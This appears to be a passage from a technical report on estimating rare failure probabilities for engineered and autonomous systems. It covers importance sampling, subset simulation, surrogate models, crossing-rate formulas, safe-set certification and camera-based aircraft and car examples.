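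With the mixture, the estimate for the car with the steering assistant is correct on average but unreliable. Of 1,000 tests, about 100 come from the operating distribution, and on average one of these falls below 28.5 km/h. That failure has a weight of about 10, so it adds the missing percentage point to the estimate. However, the chance that no test falls below that speed is 34 per cent. The engineers would need about 280 tests from the operating distribution to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one such failure, which agrees with the rule of three.

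Weights also become harder to control as the number of variables grows. A proposal that is 20 per cent too wide in one variable that does not affect the margin raises the average squared weight by 5 per cent, but the same error in 100 such variables raises it 134-fold. The number of tests needed rises at least as much. Moustapha and colleagues found that importance sampling lost more accuracy than subset simulation on problems with 20 or more variables. They centred their proposal on the most probable failure point, which does not work for their 100-variable problem because the failure boundary there is spherical in 99 of the variables.

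### Subset simulation

Subset simulation avoids having to guess a proposal. It approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events, each of which includes the next. With 1,000 samples per level, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 conditions from the operating distribution, test them and rank them by margin.
2. Set a threshold just above the 100 lowest margins. The chance that a random condition falls below it is about 0.1.
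3. Use these 100 conditions as starting points for 900 new ones. Make small random changes to a condition and accept or reject each change so that the results follow the operating distribution, restricted to margins below the threshold.
4. Set the next threshold just above the 100 lowest margins in this new group, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

The failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities. If there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and the sixth is failure itself, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. The first level takes 1,000 runs and each of the other five takes 900, for a total of 5,500. Plain Monte Carlo testing needs 100 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10 per cent.

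These two numbers of runs do not give the same accuracy. If all samples were independent, each level would add 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. Six levels would add 0.054, giving a relative error of 23 per cent. The real error is larger because each new condition resembles the one it came from. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 30,000 runs even with independent samples. That is still far fewer than plain Monte Carlo testing, which would need more than six million runs for an error of 40 per cent.

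Because the first 1,000 conditions are scattered over the whole operating distribution, the search can move towards several failure regions at once. When Moustapha and colleagues tested the methods on their 20 problems without surrogates, they named three on which plain Monte Carlo simulation failed, four on which importance sampling failed, and none on which subset simulation failed.

However, the method works only if the margin shrinks as conditions get closer to failure. A test that only gives a pass or a fail has no intermediate thresholds. The method can also miss a small failure region surrounded by conditions with large margins. If none of the first 1,000 conditions falls inside that region, the conditions around it have margins too large to pass the first threshold, so later levels search elsewhere.

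### Sampling error and surrogate error

Even 5,500 runs are too many when each simulation takes hours, so engineers often apply these methods to the surrogate model, where each run takes almost no time. The estimate then has both sampling error, from using a limited number of random conditions, and surrogate error, from inaccuracies in the surrogate's failure boundary.

Suppose the surrogate for the taller car places the boundary at 50.6 km/h instead of 51.5 km/h. A million surrogate runs then give a failure probability of 1.70 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 0.013 percentage points, although the true value is 1.07 per cent. Another million runs would reduce the standard deviation without correcting the error, which requires a real test between 50.6 and 51.5 km/h.

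Moustapha and colleagues used far more surrogate runs than necessary so that almost all the remaining error came from the surrogate itself. They ran subset simulation with 100,000 samples per level and conditional probabilities of 0.25. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ this way takes ten levels and about 775,000 surrogate runs.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, prove a bound that keeps the two errors apart. The average error in the estimated failure probability is at most

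C·E^(2κ/(κ+2)) + (P̃/√N)·√χ².

The first term is the surrogate error, where E is the surrogate's root-mean-square error in the margin under the proposal, C is a constant, and κ is larger when fewer of the proposal's conditions lie close to the boundary. If κ = 1, halving E reduces this term by 37 per cent. The second term is the sampling error, where P̃ is the failure probability according to the surrogate, N is the number of surrogate runs, and χ² measures how far the proposal is from the ideal proposal for that surrogate. N appears only in the second term, so extra surrogate runs cannot reduce the first.

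They also report an extreme case of surrogate error. They applied AK-MCS, the method that introduced the U selection rule, to a diffusion problem with 100 variables and a failure probability of 0.000139. AK-MCS met its stopping rule after the initial 220 tests because every candidate had a U of at least 2. The surrogate labelled every candidate safe, so the estimated failure probability was zero.

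### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues developed Bayesian safety validation for systems whose test results are only pass or fail. The method fits a Gaussian process surrogate to the converted results and adds three tests per round, each with a different purpose. In the formulas below, π(x) is the predicted chance of failure, σ(x) is the surrogate's standard deviation, t is the round number and c is a constant.

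1. Exploration: test the condition with the highest σ(x)·p(x)^(1/(ct)). This looks for failure regions in conditions that are both uncertain and reasonably common.
2. Boundary refinement: test the condition with the highest [π(x)(1 − π(x)) + 0.1σ(x)]·p(x)^(1/(ct)). The product π(1 − π) peaks at the predicted boundary.
3. Failure sampling: draw a condition at random from the operating distribution, restricted to conditions where π(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5. This approximates the ideal proposal.

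The exponent 1/(ct) gradually removes the preference for common conditions. If c is 1, a condition 100 times rarer than another has its score divided by 100 in the first round, by 1.6 in the tenth and by 1.05 in the hundredth. The tests therefore start on the parts of the boundary that matter most for the failure probability and later spread to the rest.

If the same condition always gives the same result, Moss and colleagues calculate the failure probability from the surrogate alone. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two variables and label each point as failing if the surrogate's predicted failure probability, π(x), is at least 0.5. They then divide the total density p(x) at the failing points by the total density at all points. Because this involves no random sampling, the only errors come from the surrogate and, to a small extent, the grid. The estimate does not account for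 surrogate error, since it treats a point with a 49 per cent predicted chance of failure as completely safe. The method is also limited to a few variables, because the grid would need 125 million points for three variables and about 31 trillion for five.

If the same condition can give different results, they use the actual test results, yᵢ, which are 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass:

P ≈ Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.

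The engineers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of tests, so the weights only need to be correct relative to each other. This introduces a small bias that disappears as the number of tests grows. To calculate the weights, the engineers must know how likely each condition was to be selected, so they also draw conditions at random in the exploration and boundary steps, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the highest score. The results also give a 99 per cent confidence interval, which the grid method does not.

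Moss and colleagues first tried Bayesian safety validation on three two-variable mathematical problems with known answers. The first has a single failure region shaped like that of the runway detector, the second has two square regions, and the third has three rounded regions and an operating distribution with several peaks. The researchers compared the method with plain Monte Carlo sampling and with population Monte Carlo, which repeatedly adapts its proposal to the samples with the largest weights. Both of those methods could use 252,500 samples per run. The estimate from Bayesian safety validation settled in fewer than 1,000 tests on every problem, and in about 100 on the first two. Plain Monte Carlo sampling could not produce an estimate for the first problem.

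They then checked how much each selection step contributes, using 90 tests on the problem with two squares. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Selection steps | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 22% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18% |
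| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 25% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone had by far the largest error, because it can keep refining one failure region without searching for the other. This is strong evidence against spending the whole budget at the boundary. Exploration alone estimated the failure probability almost as well as all three steps together (4.4 against 3.6 per cent error), and with five runs the difference could be due to chance. Combining the steps had a clearer effect on the failures found. It found about seven times as many as exploration alone, and the most probable one was about eight times as likely to occur in operation. Engineers who want to repair the system need these failures as well as the estimated probability.

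The second estimator was tested on a system with random outcomes, a simulated agent that moves along a line and has to stop near a target but can measure its position well only near a light some distance away. In a version where 15 per cent of plain runs failed, the estimator was about as accurate as plain sampling. In a version with rare failures, about 9 per cent of the estimator's tests failed, compared with 0.041 per cent of plain runs, and its estimate varied less than plain sampling's for the same number of tests. The reference value of 0.00041 for the failure probability has a relative error of 16 per cent itself, because only about 41 of the 100,000 plain runs behind it failed.

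### The runway detector

The runway detector marks the corners of the runway in each camera image so that a landing aircraft can work out its position. Moss and colleagues generated the images with the flight simulator X-Plane and counted a failure whenever the detector missed the runway. The glide slope ranged from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles.

Their operating distribution assumes a normally distributed glide slope with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. A glide slope of 7 degrees is therefore eight standard deviations from the mean, and a failure there adds practically nothing to the failure probability. The distribution also gives more weight to conditions close to the runway, with about two thirds of them within one nautical mile.

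After 333 rounds of three tests, or 999 tests in total, the method found several separate failure regions. The estimated failure probability settled after just over 400 tests and ended at 0.0058. With 999 tests, plain Monte Carlo testing would have produced only about six failures and a relative error of about 41 per cent. It would need about 17,000 tests to reduce that error to 10 per cent.

The true failure probability of the detector is unknown, so nobody can say how accurate the estimate of 0.0058 is. The estimate is also for a single image, not for a whole landing. An aircraft takes many images during one approach, and the detector may miss the runway in several consecutive images or in just one. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed operating distribution, which they would prefer to learn from flight data. They also suggest adding variables such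 as roll angle, weather, time of day and airport, but the grid would then be too large.

### Using the same tests for the surrogate and the estimate

Engineers often spend part of their budget on fitting a surrogate, use it to design a proposal, and then spend the rest on new tests drawn from that proposal. Renganathan and Booth consider this wasteful, because most of the tests used to fit the surrogate then contribute nothing to the estimate. In their method, every test does both jobs:

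1. Fit a Gaussian process to all tests so far and calculate π(x), the chance of failure.
2. Draw ten million conditions from the operating distribution and weight each by π(x)⁰·⁹⁷. Place a small bell curve on each weighted condition and add them up to get a smooth density.
3. Mix this density with the operating distribution, whose share starts at 30 per cent and slowly shrinks.
4. Draw five conditions from the mixture, run the real tests and return to step 1.

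Step 3 is a defensive mixture, which reserves some tests for finding failure regions that the surrogate has missed. On a mathematical function with four failure regions, the five starting tests found only one, but the method had found all four after 45 tests. The next table compares the number of tests the method took to reach an accurate estimate with the number that plain Monte Carlo sampling would need for a 10 per cent error.

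| Problem | Variables | Failure probability | Tests | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-region function, lower threshold | 2 | 0.0020 | about 100 | 50,000 |
| Four-region function, higher threshold | 2 | 0.000091 | about 200 | 1.1 million |
| Beam that bends too far | 4 | 0.00035 | about 75 | 290,000 |
| Shaft that yields or twists too far | 5 | 0.0000047 | fewer than 100 | 21 million |

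They remove surrogate error by adding a correction to the estimate. They first calculate the failure probability from a very large number of surrogate runs. Then, using the real tests, they add the weight of each failure that the surrogate labelled safe and subtract the weight of each pass that it labelled failing. For the taller car, the surrogate gave 1.70 per cent, and the correction should average −0.63 percentage points, bringing the estimate down to 1.07 per cent.

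Renganathan and Booth describe the corrected estimate as unbiased, but this requires tests that were not used to fit the surrogate. A noise-free Gaussian process reproduces every result used to fit it, so it never mislabels those tests and they add nothing to the correction. Only the tests run since the last fit can reveal an error, and each round has just five. The good results therefore mainly show that the surrogate was accurate on these smooth problems. Engineers who want an independent correction should keep some weighted tests out of the fit.

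The method uses Gaussian processes and sums of bell curves, which both work poorly with many variables. Renganathan and Booth also warn that jumps in the margin could slow the method down.

### Surrogate-guided sampling with 100 variables

Gao and Karniadakis replace the Gaussian process with a neural network, which can handle more variables. Part of the network compresses the 100 inputs to ten numbers. The proposal starts as the operating distribution and moves towards the failure region in stages. At each stage, the method draws 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and simulates 70 of them. It gives priority to candidates that are close to the predicted boundary and far from earlier tests, using the ten compressed numbers to measure the distance from earlier tests. A standard neural network gives no standard deviation, so this distance replaces σ(x) in the selection rule.

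The tests used a two-variable function with four failure regions and three physical simulations with 100 variables each. The table gives the estimated failure probability, averaged over 50 runs, in units of 10⁻⁵. The reference values come from much larger numbers of real simulations.

| Problem | Reference | Importance sampling without a surrogate | Surrogate, selected tests | Surrogate, random tests |
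|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four regions | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.076 |
| Diffusion | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Heating over time | 5.93 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 2.2 |
| Steady heat conduction | 7.63 | 7.67 | 7.57 | 4.39 |

The average estimates were within 3 per cent of the reference with selected tests, but 22 to 63 per cent too low with a similar number of tests chosen at random from the same candidates. All the surrogate runs used the same kind of network and proposal, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the tests well.

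For the 100-variable problems, Gao and Karniadakis report about 220 real simulations per run, compared with about 4,200 without a surrogate, a 19-fold reduction. But that count includes only a fiftieth of the 512 initial simulations, which they ran once and used for all 50 runs. An engineer who needs one estimate would have to run about 720 simulations, so the reduction is closer to sixfold. AK-MCS, which returned zero on the diffusion problem, had only 220 simulations in total. Because all 50 runs started from the same surrogate, the spread of their results doesn't include the error that an unlucky initial batch could cause.

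The method also has no correction term. Its final estimate uses only the surrogate's labels, so it omits any failure region the surrogate missed. The proposal is a mixture of several components, and Gao and Karniadakis matched the number of components to the number of main failure regions in each problem. Engineers testing a new system do not know how many main failure regions it has. If they choose too few components, the proposal may leave out a region, and the method will then select no tests there.

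## Estimating the chance of crossing from safe to unsafe in operation

A failure probability calculated from the operating distribution applies to one randomly drawn condition. A car or ship runs for hours while its condition keeps changing, so it has many chances to fail. Engineers therefore also need the probability that a currently safe system will enter the failure region within a given time T.

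### One moment and one hour

Marelli, Schär and Sudret (2026), in *Time-variant reliability using time-dependent surrogate models*, distinguish the instantaneous failure probability, which applies to a single moment, from the cumulative failure probability, which applies to a whole period. With g(t) as the margin at time t, the cumulative failure probability is

P(T) = P(g(t) ≤ 0 for some t between 0 and T).

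This is the probability that the lowest margin during the period is zero or less.

Suppose a car uses a camera to stay in its lane, with 0.8 m of free space on each side, and its sideways deviation from the centre of its lane follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The left line is then four standard deviations away, and the chance that the car is over it at a random moment is 0.003 per cent. The chance that the car crosses that line at least once in an hour can be some 3,000 times higher, at about 9 per cent, because the car swings from side to side hundreds of times an hour.

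### The crossing rate

The crossing rate, ν(t), is the expected number of passages from the safe region into the failure region per unit of time. For a very short interval Δ, it is

ν(t) = P(g(t) > 0 and g(t + Δ) ≤ 0) / Δ.

A system that fails during the period either starts in the failure region or crosses into it at least once. The chance of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings, so

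P(T) ≤ P(g(0) ≤ 0) + ∫ ν(t) dt,

where the integral runs from 0 to T.

*Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes* (Kratz, 2006), a survey of the mathematics, also gives a limit on how far this bound can exceed the true probability. The excess is at most the sum of the expected number of pairs of entries into the failure region, the expected number of pairs of exits, and the chance that the system is in the failure region at both the start and the end. The bound is therefore tight when a second crossing is unlikely and loose when crossings come in groups.

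If crossings occur independently at a constant rate ν and the system starts safe, the probability of failure within time T is 1 − exp(−νT). At 0.1 crossings an hour, this is 9.5 per cent for one hour, close to the upper bound νT of 10 per cent. For ten hours it is 63 per cent, while the bound is 100 per cent.

### Rice's formula

Engineers rarely have to count crossings to find the rate if the quantity they are watching varies smoothly. In the 1940s Stephen Rice derived a formula that needs only the joint density p(b, z) of the quantity's value and its rate of change, z, at the limit b:

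ν = ∫ z p(b, z) dz, for z from 0 to infinity.

The rate is high if the system is often near the limit and moves quickly towards it when it is there.

For a stationary Gaussian process, whose statistical properties do not change over time, the value and the rate of change at any moment are independent. The integral then splits into two factors. With a mean of zero, a standard deviation of σ for the value and a standard deviation of σ′ for its rate of change, the density at the limit is exp(−b²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)). The average outward speed, counting inward movement as zero, is σ′/√(2π). Their product is

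ν = (σ′/2πσ) exp(−b²/2σ²).

Suppose the car's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, so σ′/σ is 0.5 per second. The first factor is then 0.08 per second, or 286 per hour, which is how often the car crosses the centre of the lane from right to left. Multiplying by the exponential gives the lower rate at which it crosses a line further out.

| Free space on the left | In standard deviations | Crossings per hour | Average time between crossings |
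|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 3 | 3.2 | 19 minutes |
| 0.8 m | 4 | 0.096 | 10 hours |
| 1.0 m | 5 | 0.0011 | 39 days |
| 1.2 m | 6 | 0.0000044 | 26 years |

If the lane has the same free space on the right, the total rate is twice as high.

Moving the line from 0.8 to 1.0 m cuts the crossing rate by a factor of 90. The rate is just as sensitive to errors in σ. If σ and σ′ are both 10 per cent larger than the engineers believe, the car crosses a line at 0.8 m four times as often. Doubling σ′ alone only doubles the rate.

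### When the formula gives the wrong rate

The simple formula assumes a stationary Gaussian process. If wind or traffic changes during a trip, σ changes too, so engineers have to calculate the crossing rate separately for each part of the trip. *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes* (2023) derives a version for any Gaussian process, including those whose average drifts or whose rate of change depends on their value.

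The Gaussian assumption is harder to replace. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) gives the standard justification, that a linear system driven by zero-mean Gaussian disturbances has a Gaussian response. But feedback control often makes a system nonlinear. If the car's steering has a limited turning speed, it corrects small deviations fully but large ones too slowly, so large deviations occur more often than a Gaussian distribution predicts. A controller that steers hard near the line makes them occur less often than predicted. Most recorded driving lies within two or three standard deviations of the centre, where both cars could look Gaussian, but the crossing rate depends on deviations of four or five.

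Learned components can also fail suddenly. Suppose the camera system misreads a road marking once in 100 hours and steers the car out of its lane. This adds 0.01 crossings an hour, about ten times the rate in the table for a line at 1.0 m. Widening the lane further would hardly help, because misread markings cause almost all of the remaining risk.

Dalmao and Mordecki (2012), in *Rice Formula for processes with jumps and applications*, count smooth crossings and jumps across the limit separately. In one of their examples, jumps become unimportant as the limit moves further away, but in another, where the jumps add up over time, they remain important at any distance. In the second example, jumps add 20 to 50 per cent to the number of smooth crossings at distant limits if the jumps have the same standard deviation as the smooth part, σ′/σ is 0.5 per second, and a jump comes every ten seconds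 on average. The main theorem assumes that jumps occur independently of the smooth movement, which is not true of a controller that switches mode when the car nears the line.

The process must also be smooth because, according to Kratz, the expected number of crossings is finite only if the rate of change has a finite variance. Noise can make raw sensor readings cross a limit many times while the car itself crosses once, and faster sampling produces more of these apparent crossings. Engineers should therefore calculate the rate from the car's physical movement, with the measurement noise filtered out.

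Even a correct crossing rate can give a misleading failure probability if some systems are much worse than others. Suppose one car in 100 has a misaligned camera and crosses the line ten times an hour, while the others never cross. The average rate is 0.1 crossings an hour, which gives an upper bound of 10 per cent on the chance that a randomly chosen car crosses within an hour. The true chance is 1 per cent, because the same car accounts for all the crossings. Zhang, Lu and Zhao note in *Evaluating the exact value of failure probability based on conditional outcrossing rate* that crossing-rate methods generally give only an upper bound and so overestimate the risk.

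Tu and Wang (2026), in *Time-dependent reliability analysis with series expansion and equivalent-plane approach*, measured such errors on a corroding steel beam under a randomly varying load. A simulation of 100 million load histories gave a failure probability of 0.0133 per cent over 20 years. PHI2, an established crossing-rate method, differed from the simulation by up to 46.9 per cent, and its error grew with the length of the period. Their method, which combines the failure probabilities at 100 moments and accounts for the correlation between them, differed by at most 12.8 per cent.

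### Simulating whole runs

When no formula fits, engineers can simulate complete runs and count those in which the system fails. Marelli and colleagues say that estimating typical structural failure probabilities this way takes 100,000 or more runs, which is too many for a detailed simulation.

A surrogate model that directly predicts the lowest margin in each run can be inaccurate, because a small change in the inputs can shift the most dangerous moment from one part of the run to another, which puts a kink in the response. Marelli and colleagues instead use surrogates that predict the next moment from the last few moments and the current disturbances, and repeat this step for the whole run. One version first predicts intermediate quantities inside the system, and another summarises a longer stretch of the past. Ordinary runs contain few extreme responses, so Marelli and colleagues train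 both versions on a selection that favours strong disturbances. They report accurate failure probabilities for a vehicle suspension and a vibrating structure whose response depends on its history. But the predictions of a conventional surrogate of this type can become unstable over long runs if engineers choose the wrong stretch of the past for it to use.

Importance sampling can also reduce the number of runs, but it has to change the disturbances throughout a run without making the weights useless. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its time steps, so if each of 200 steps has a weight of 0.9, the run's weight is less than one billionth.

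The right disturbance also depends on what the system is doing. To make a balancing pendulum fall, engineers have to push it left when it leans left and right when it leans right. A proposal that ignores the state either pushes in one direction only, and misses half the failures, or pushes at random and wastes most of its effort. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, therefore train a neural network to choose the distribution of the next disturbance from the current state:

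1. Start with a network that reproduces the ordinary disturbances.
2. Simulate a group of runs with the network's disturbances.
3. Keep or replace earlier runs so that the collection moves towards likely failures. Runs that come close to failure also count, because early groups may contain no failures at all.
4. Retrain the network to make the disturbances in this collection more likely, and return to step 2.
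5. After a fixed number of rounds, calculate the failure probability from the weighted results of all the simulated runs.

The method was compared with plain Monte Carlo testing on four simulated systems. The errors in the table are averages over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Failure probability | Time steps | Error, plain Monte Carlo | Error, state-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
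| Balancing pendulum | 0.0000196 | 20 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 0.0000590 | 100 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 0.0000223 | 40 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 0.0000659 | 200 | 74% | 9% |

Plain Monte Carlo testing did badly because 50,000 runs contain only one to three failures on average. A proposal that ignored the state found only one of the pendulum's two ways of falling and underestimated the failure probability by about half. The reference values come from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, these would include about 200 failures, which gives the reference value an error of about 7 per cent. The 6 per cent error for the pendulum is therefore too small to distinguish from the reference error.

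The simulated failures also showed how the systems fail. The F-16 controller first levels the wings and then pulls up. The network learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delayed the manoeuvre until the aircraft hit the ground.

### States that can no longer avoid failure

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 20 m/s, it stops in 25 m if it brakes at 8 m/s² and 67 m if it brakes at 3 m/s².

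Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h is 40 m from a stationary truck and starts braking immediately. If failure means touching the truck, the margin is 40 m regardless of how hard the car can brake. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it stops with 15 m to spare. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it hits the truck at about 46 km/h. In the second case, the car can no longer avoid failure by braking, even though it has not yet touched the truck.

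A margin based on distance alone reveals this only at the moment of impact. A better margin compares the distance d with the stopping distance:

g = d − v²/(2a).

This margin is 15 m for the first car and −27 m for the second. A half-second delay before braking lowers both values by 10 m. A crossing occurs when the margin falls below zero and the car can no longer stop in time, so the crossing rate is how often that happens.

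For most systems, no such simple formula exists. Reachability analysis calculates which states a system can reach and which it can still avoid. Engineers can find the states in which failure is unavoidable by working backwards from failure. They first mark every failed state. They then mark every state from which all available control actions lead to a marked state in the next time step, and repeat this second step until it adds no new states. The system can stay safe from any unmarked state if it always takes a suitable action.

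Engineers use several kinds of safe set, depending on the task:

- In a controlled invariant set, the controller can keep the system inside the set indefinitely.
- From a backward-reachable set, the system can reach a target.
- From a reach-avoid set, the system can reach a target without breaking a safety limit on the way.

These calculations quickly become too large as variables are added. With 100 values per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 states, but one with twelve has 10²⁴. Engineers therefore use a simplified model or train a neural network to approximate the set. The result is a candidate safe set, the starting states from which the simplified model predicts the system will stay safe. Some of these states may lead to failure in the real system, for example because its brakes are weaker than the model assumes or its controller does not take the best available action.

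### Testing a candidate safe set

In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and DNV developed a method for estimating how often a system fails after starting in a state thought to be safe. The method takes a candidate safe set, an operating distribution over its states and a detailed simulator that reports whether a run from a given starting state fails. It returns an upper bound on the failure probability, which holds with a confidence that the engineers choose.

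1. Search for the failure boundary inside the candidate set. The method fits a Gaussian process to pass/fail results coded as 0 and 1. Most new tests go where a version of the straddle score is best, and a fixed share go to random states.
2. Draw a simple shape around the predicted failure region. Dietrich and colleagues use the smallest convex shape that contains it, which may also include some safe states. If the failures lie in several groups, engineers can draw a separate shape around each.
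3. Build a defensive mixture, with a share α of the tests spread evenly over this shape. The largest possible weight is then W = 1/(1 − α).
4. Draw N new tests from the mixture, run them and calculate the bound.

Each test in step 4 has a value Z, which is its weight if it fails and zero if it passes. With Z̄ as the average of these values and V as their variance, the bound is

ε = Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

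The true failure probability is at most ε with confidence at least 1 − β. The first term in the formula is the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. The second allows for scatter in the results, and the third for rare results with large weights that the tests may have missed. Dietrich and colleagues derive the formula by dividing each Z by W and applying an existing bound for values between 0 and 1.

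The bound holds for any number of tests, unlike the usual error estimate. A poor boundary search makes the bound looser but doesn't invalidate it, because W limits the weight of any failure outside the predicted region. Tests from the boundary search cannot count towards N, because the method chose them one after another and the bound requires independent draws from the mixture.

Choosing a larger α produces more failures and can reduce V, but it also increases W. With a million tests and β = 10⁻⁶, the third term is 0.00004 for α = 0.15 and 0.00034 for α = 0.9.

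### A braking car and a small drone

In the first case study, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another vehicle and must brake without hitting it. Dietrich and colleagues calculated the candidate safe set for a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is typical of hard braking. They tested that set with a car that brakes at only 3 m/s². A run failed if the distance between the vehicles reached zero within 10 seconds.

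The failures lay in a small region near the edge of the candidate set. A reference simulation with 100 million runs gave a failure probability of 0.00845. The new bound exceeded this value by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N. The standard method, used for comparison, draws all its tests from the operating distribution and calculates an upper limit from the number of failures. The excess of its bound shrank at a rate closer to 1/√N and varied more. To reduce the excess tenfold, the new method needs about ten times as many tests and the standard method about a hundred times as many. The new method's faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because the tests from the operating distribution keep V above zero and the second term eventually dominates.

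Dietrich and colleagues gave every state in the candidate set the same probability, so 0.00845 is the share of the set that leads to a crash, not a crash rate. In real driving, some combinations of speed and distance are more common than others. To calculate a rate per hour, engineers would need to know how often the vehicle ahead brakes and the distribution of states at the moment it does. If the failure probability were still 0.00845 under that distribution and the vehicle ahead braked hard once in 100 hours, the car would crash about once in 12,000 hours.

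The second case study is a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) whose state has twelve variables. It had to be above 0.92 m within one second and stay above that height, and it could never exceed 1.5 m during the five-second run. Its starting states came from a box around its normal position, speed and orientation. The table shows the results for a million tests, with α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶.

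| | Failure probability | Excess over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference from 100 million runs | 0.0137 | |
| Bound from the new method | 0.0138 | 0.0001 |
| Bound from the standard method | 0.0143 | 0.0006 |

The new bound is only 3.5 per cent lower than the standard one, so the choice of method affects the decision only if the acceptable limit lies between 0.0138 and 0.0143. The standard method already works well because failures are fairly common here, with about 13,700 expected in a million ordinary tests. The standard method would need about 30 million tests to match the new bound, and few engineers would run that many for so small an improvement.

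Even this gain needs confirmation. If only 15 per cent of the tests are aimed at failures and the targeting is perfect, the formula gives an average bound of about 0.0139. Rounding and chance could explain the reported 0.0138, but the targeting was not perfect. The predicted failure region missed some failures because the search concentrated on two height-related variables, while the failures were scattered across the other ten.

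The method should be more useful when failures are rarer, provided that the boundary search finds most of them. DNV points out that the guarantee also depends on the simulator and the operating distribution. A confidence of 99.9999 per cent accounts only for random sampling error in step 4. If the real drone has a weaker motor than the simulated one, the bound can be wrong however many simulations the engineers run.

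### Correcting a learned safe set

If too many states in a candidate set fail, engineers have to correct the set. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) does this for sets that a neural network has learned. Its example is a simulated race in which a drone has to overtake another and reach a gate while keeping its distance and staying below an altitude limit. The network gives each state a value, positive if it predicts that the drone will succeed.

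Earlier methods by Lin and Bansal leave the network's predictions unchanged and only raise the value a state needs to count as safe. This works if the network overestimates safety by the same amount everywhere. If it overestimates safety in some places and underestimates it in others, raising the threshold excludes safe states along with unsafe ones.

Deglurkar and colleagues instead use the network's values as the starting point for a Gaussian process and correct it with simulated runs. They run each new test at the state closest to the predicted boundary. They use about 100 separate random states to check how often the corrected set mislabels a state, and they stop testing when the estimated error is low enough everywhere.

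The experiments varied only two to four of the twelve variables at a time. With two variables, the successful trials needed at most 222 simulated runs, including the random states. Testing near the boundary took about as many runs as testing at random, but tended to produce a set with fewer wrong labels.

The set is an improvement, but its guarantee is weak. With about 90 per cent confidence, at most 9.9 per cent of states have the wrong label when two variables change. The limit rises to about 17 per cent for three variables and 21 per cent for four. In the same two-variable example, the earlier methods gave limits between 0.3 and 5 per cent, although the strictest of these required more tests. The limits are not fully comparable, because the earlier methods count only unsafe states inside the set, while the new one also counts safe states outside it.

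Most of the 9.9 per cent comes from a fixed allowance of 8 percentage points for errors in the method's estimate of where it is wrong. More boundary tests cannot reduce this allowance. Engineers could lower it by choosing stricter settings, but they would then need more random states and might have to test for longer.

A guarantee of 9.9 per cent is far too weak for a safety limit of one failure in 10,000 starts. Engineers could still use the method to correct the set, then test the corrected set with new, independent runs, as Dietrich and colleagues do. By the rule of three, about 30,000 failure-free runs drawn from the operating distribution would support that limit.

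## Learned components: many inputs, irregular boundaries and random outcomes

Failure maps are easiest to draw when a system has few variables, its margin changes gradually and the same test always gives the same result. A neural network that processes camera images can break all three conditions. A colour image of 800 by 600 pixels contains 1.44 million values. Two almost identical images can lead to different decisions, and a repeated driving scenario can end differently because a pedestrian takes another path.

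### Scenario parameters in place of images

Engineers vary a few scenario parameters, such as time of day or fog density, and use a simulator to produce the images. They cannot search 1.44 million pixel values directly, and nearly all combinations of those values would look like static.

NASA's analysis tool SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) works this way. He, Yu and colleagues, in *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, applied it to an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the image of a camera on the wing, and a simple controller turns these estimates into rudder commands. A simulated run failed if the aircraft strayed too far from the centre line. They varied three kinds of condition:

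- **Brightness and contrast.** Poor settings sent the aircraft off the runway, usually to the left. The boundary between good and poor settings was curved.
- **Dirt on the lens.** A black square 10 pixels wide did little harm in most parts of the image, but it caused large deviations in some places near the horizon and the front wheel.
- **Time of day.** The success rate was high from about 9 am, the hour of the training images, until 1 pm. It then dropped sharply because the wing cast a shadow on the runway.

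Engineers who had varied only brightness and contrast would have missed the shadow and marked a clear afternoon as safe. Even the time of day is only a proxy for the shadow. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow would fall at a different hour, so the 1 pm boundary would not apply.

A map can also link a failure to the wrong parameter. One run in the brightness and contrast experiment failed because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never left its starting point. Unless engineers look at individual failures, they will count such a run as part of the failure region for its camera settings.

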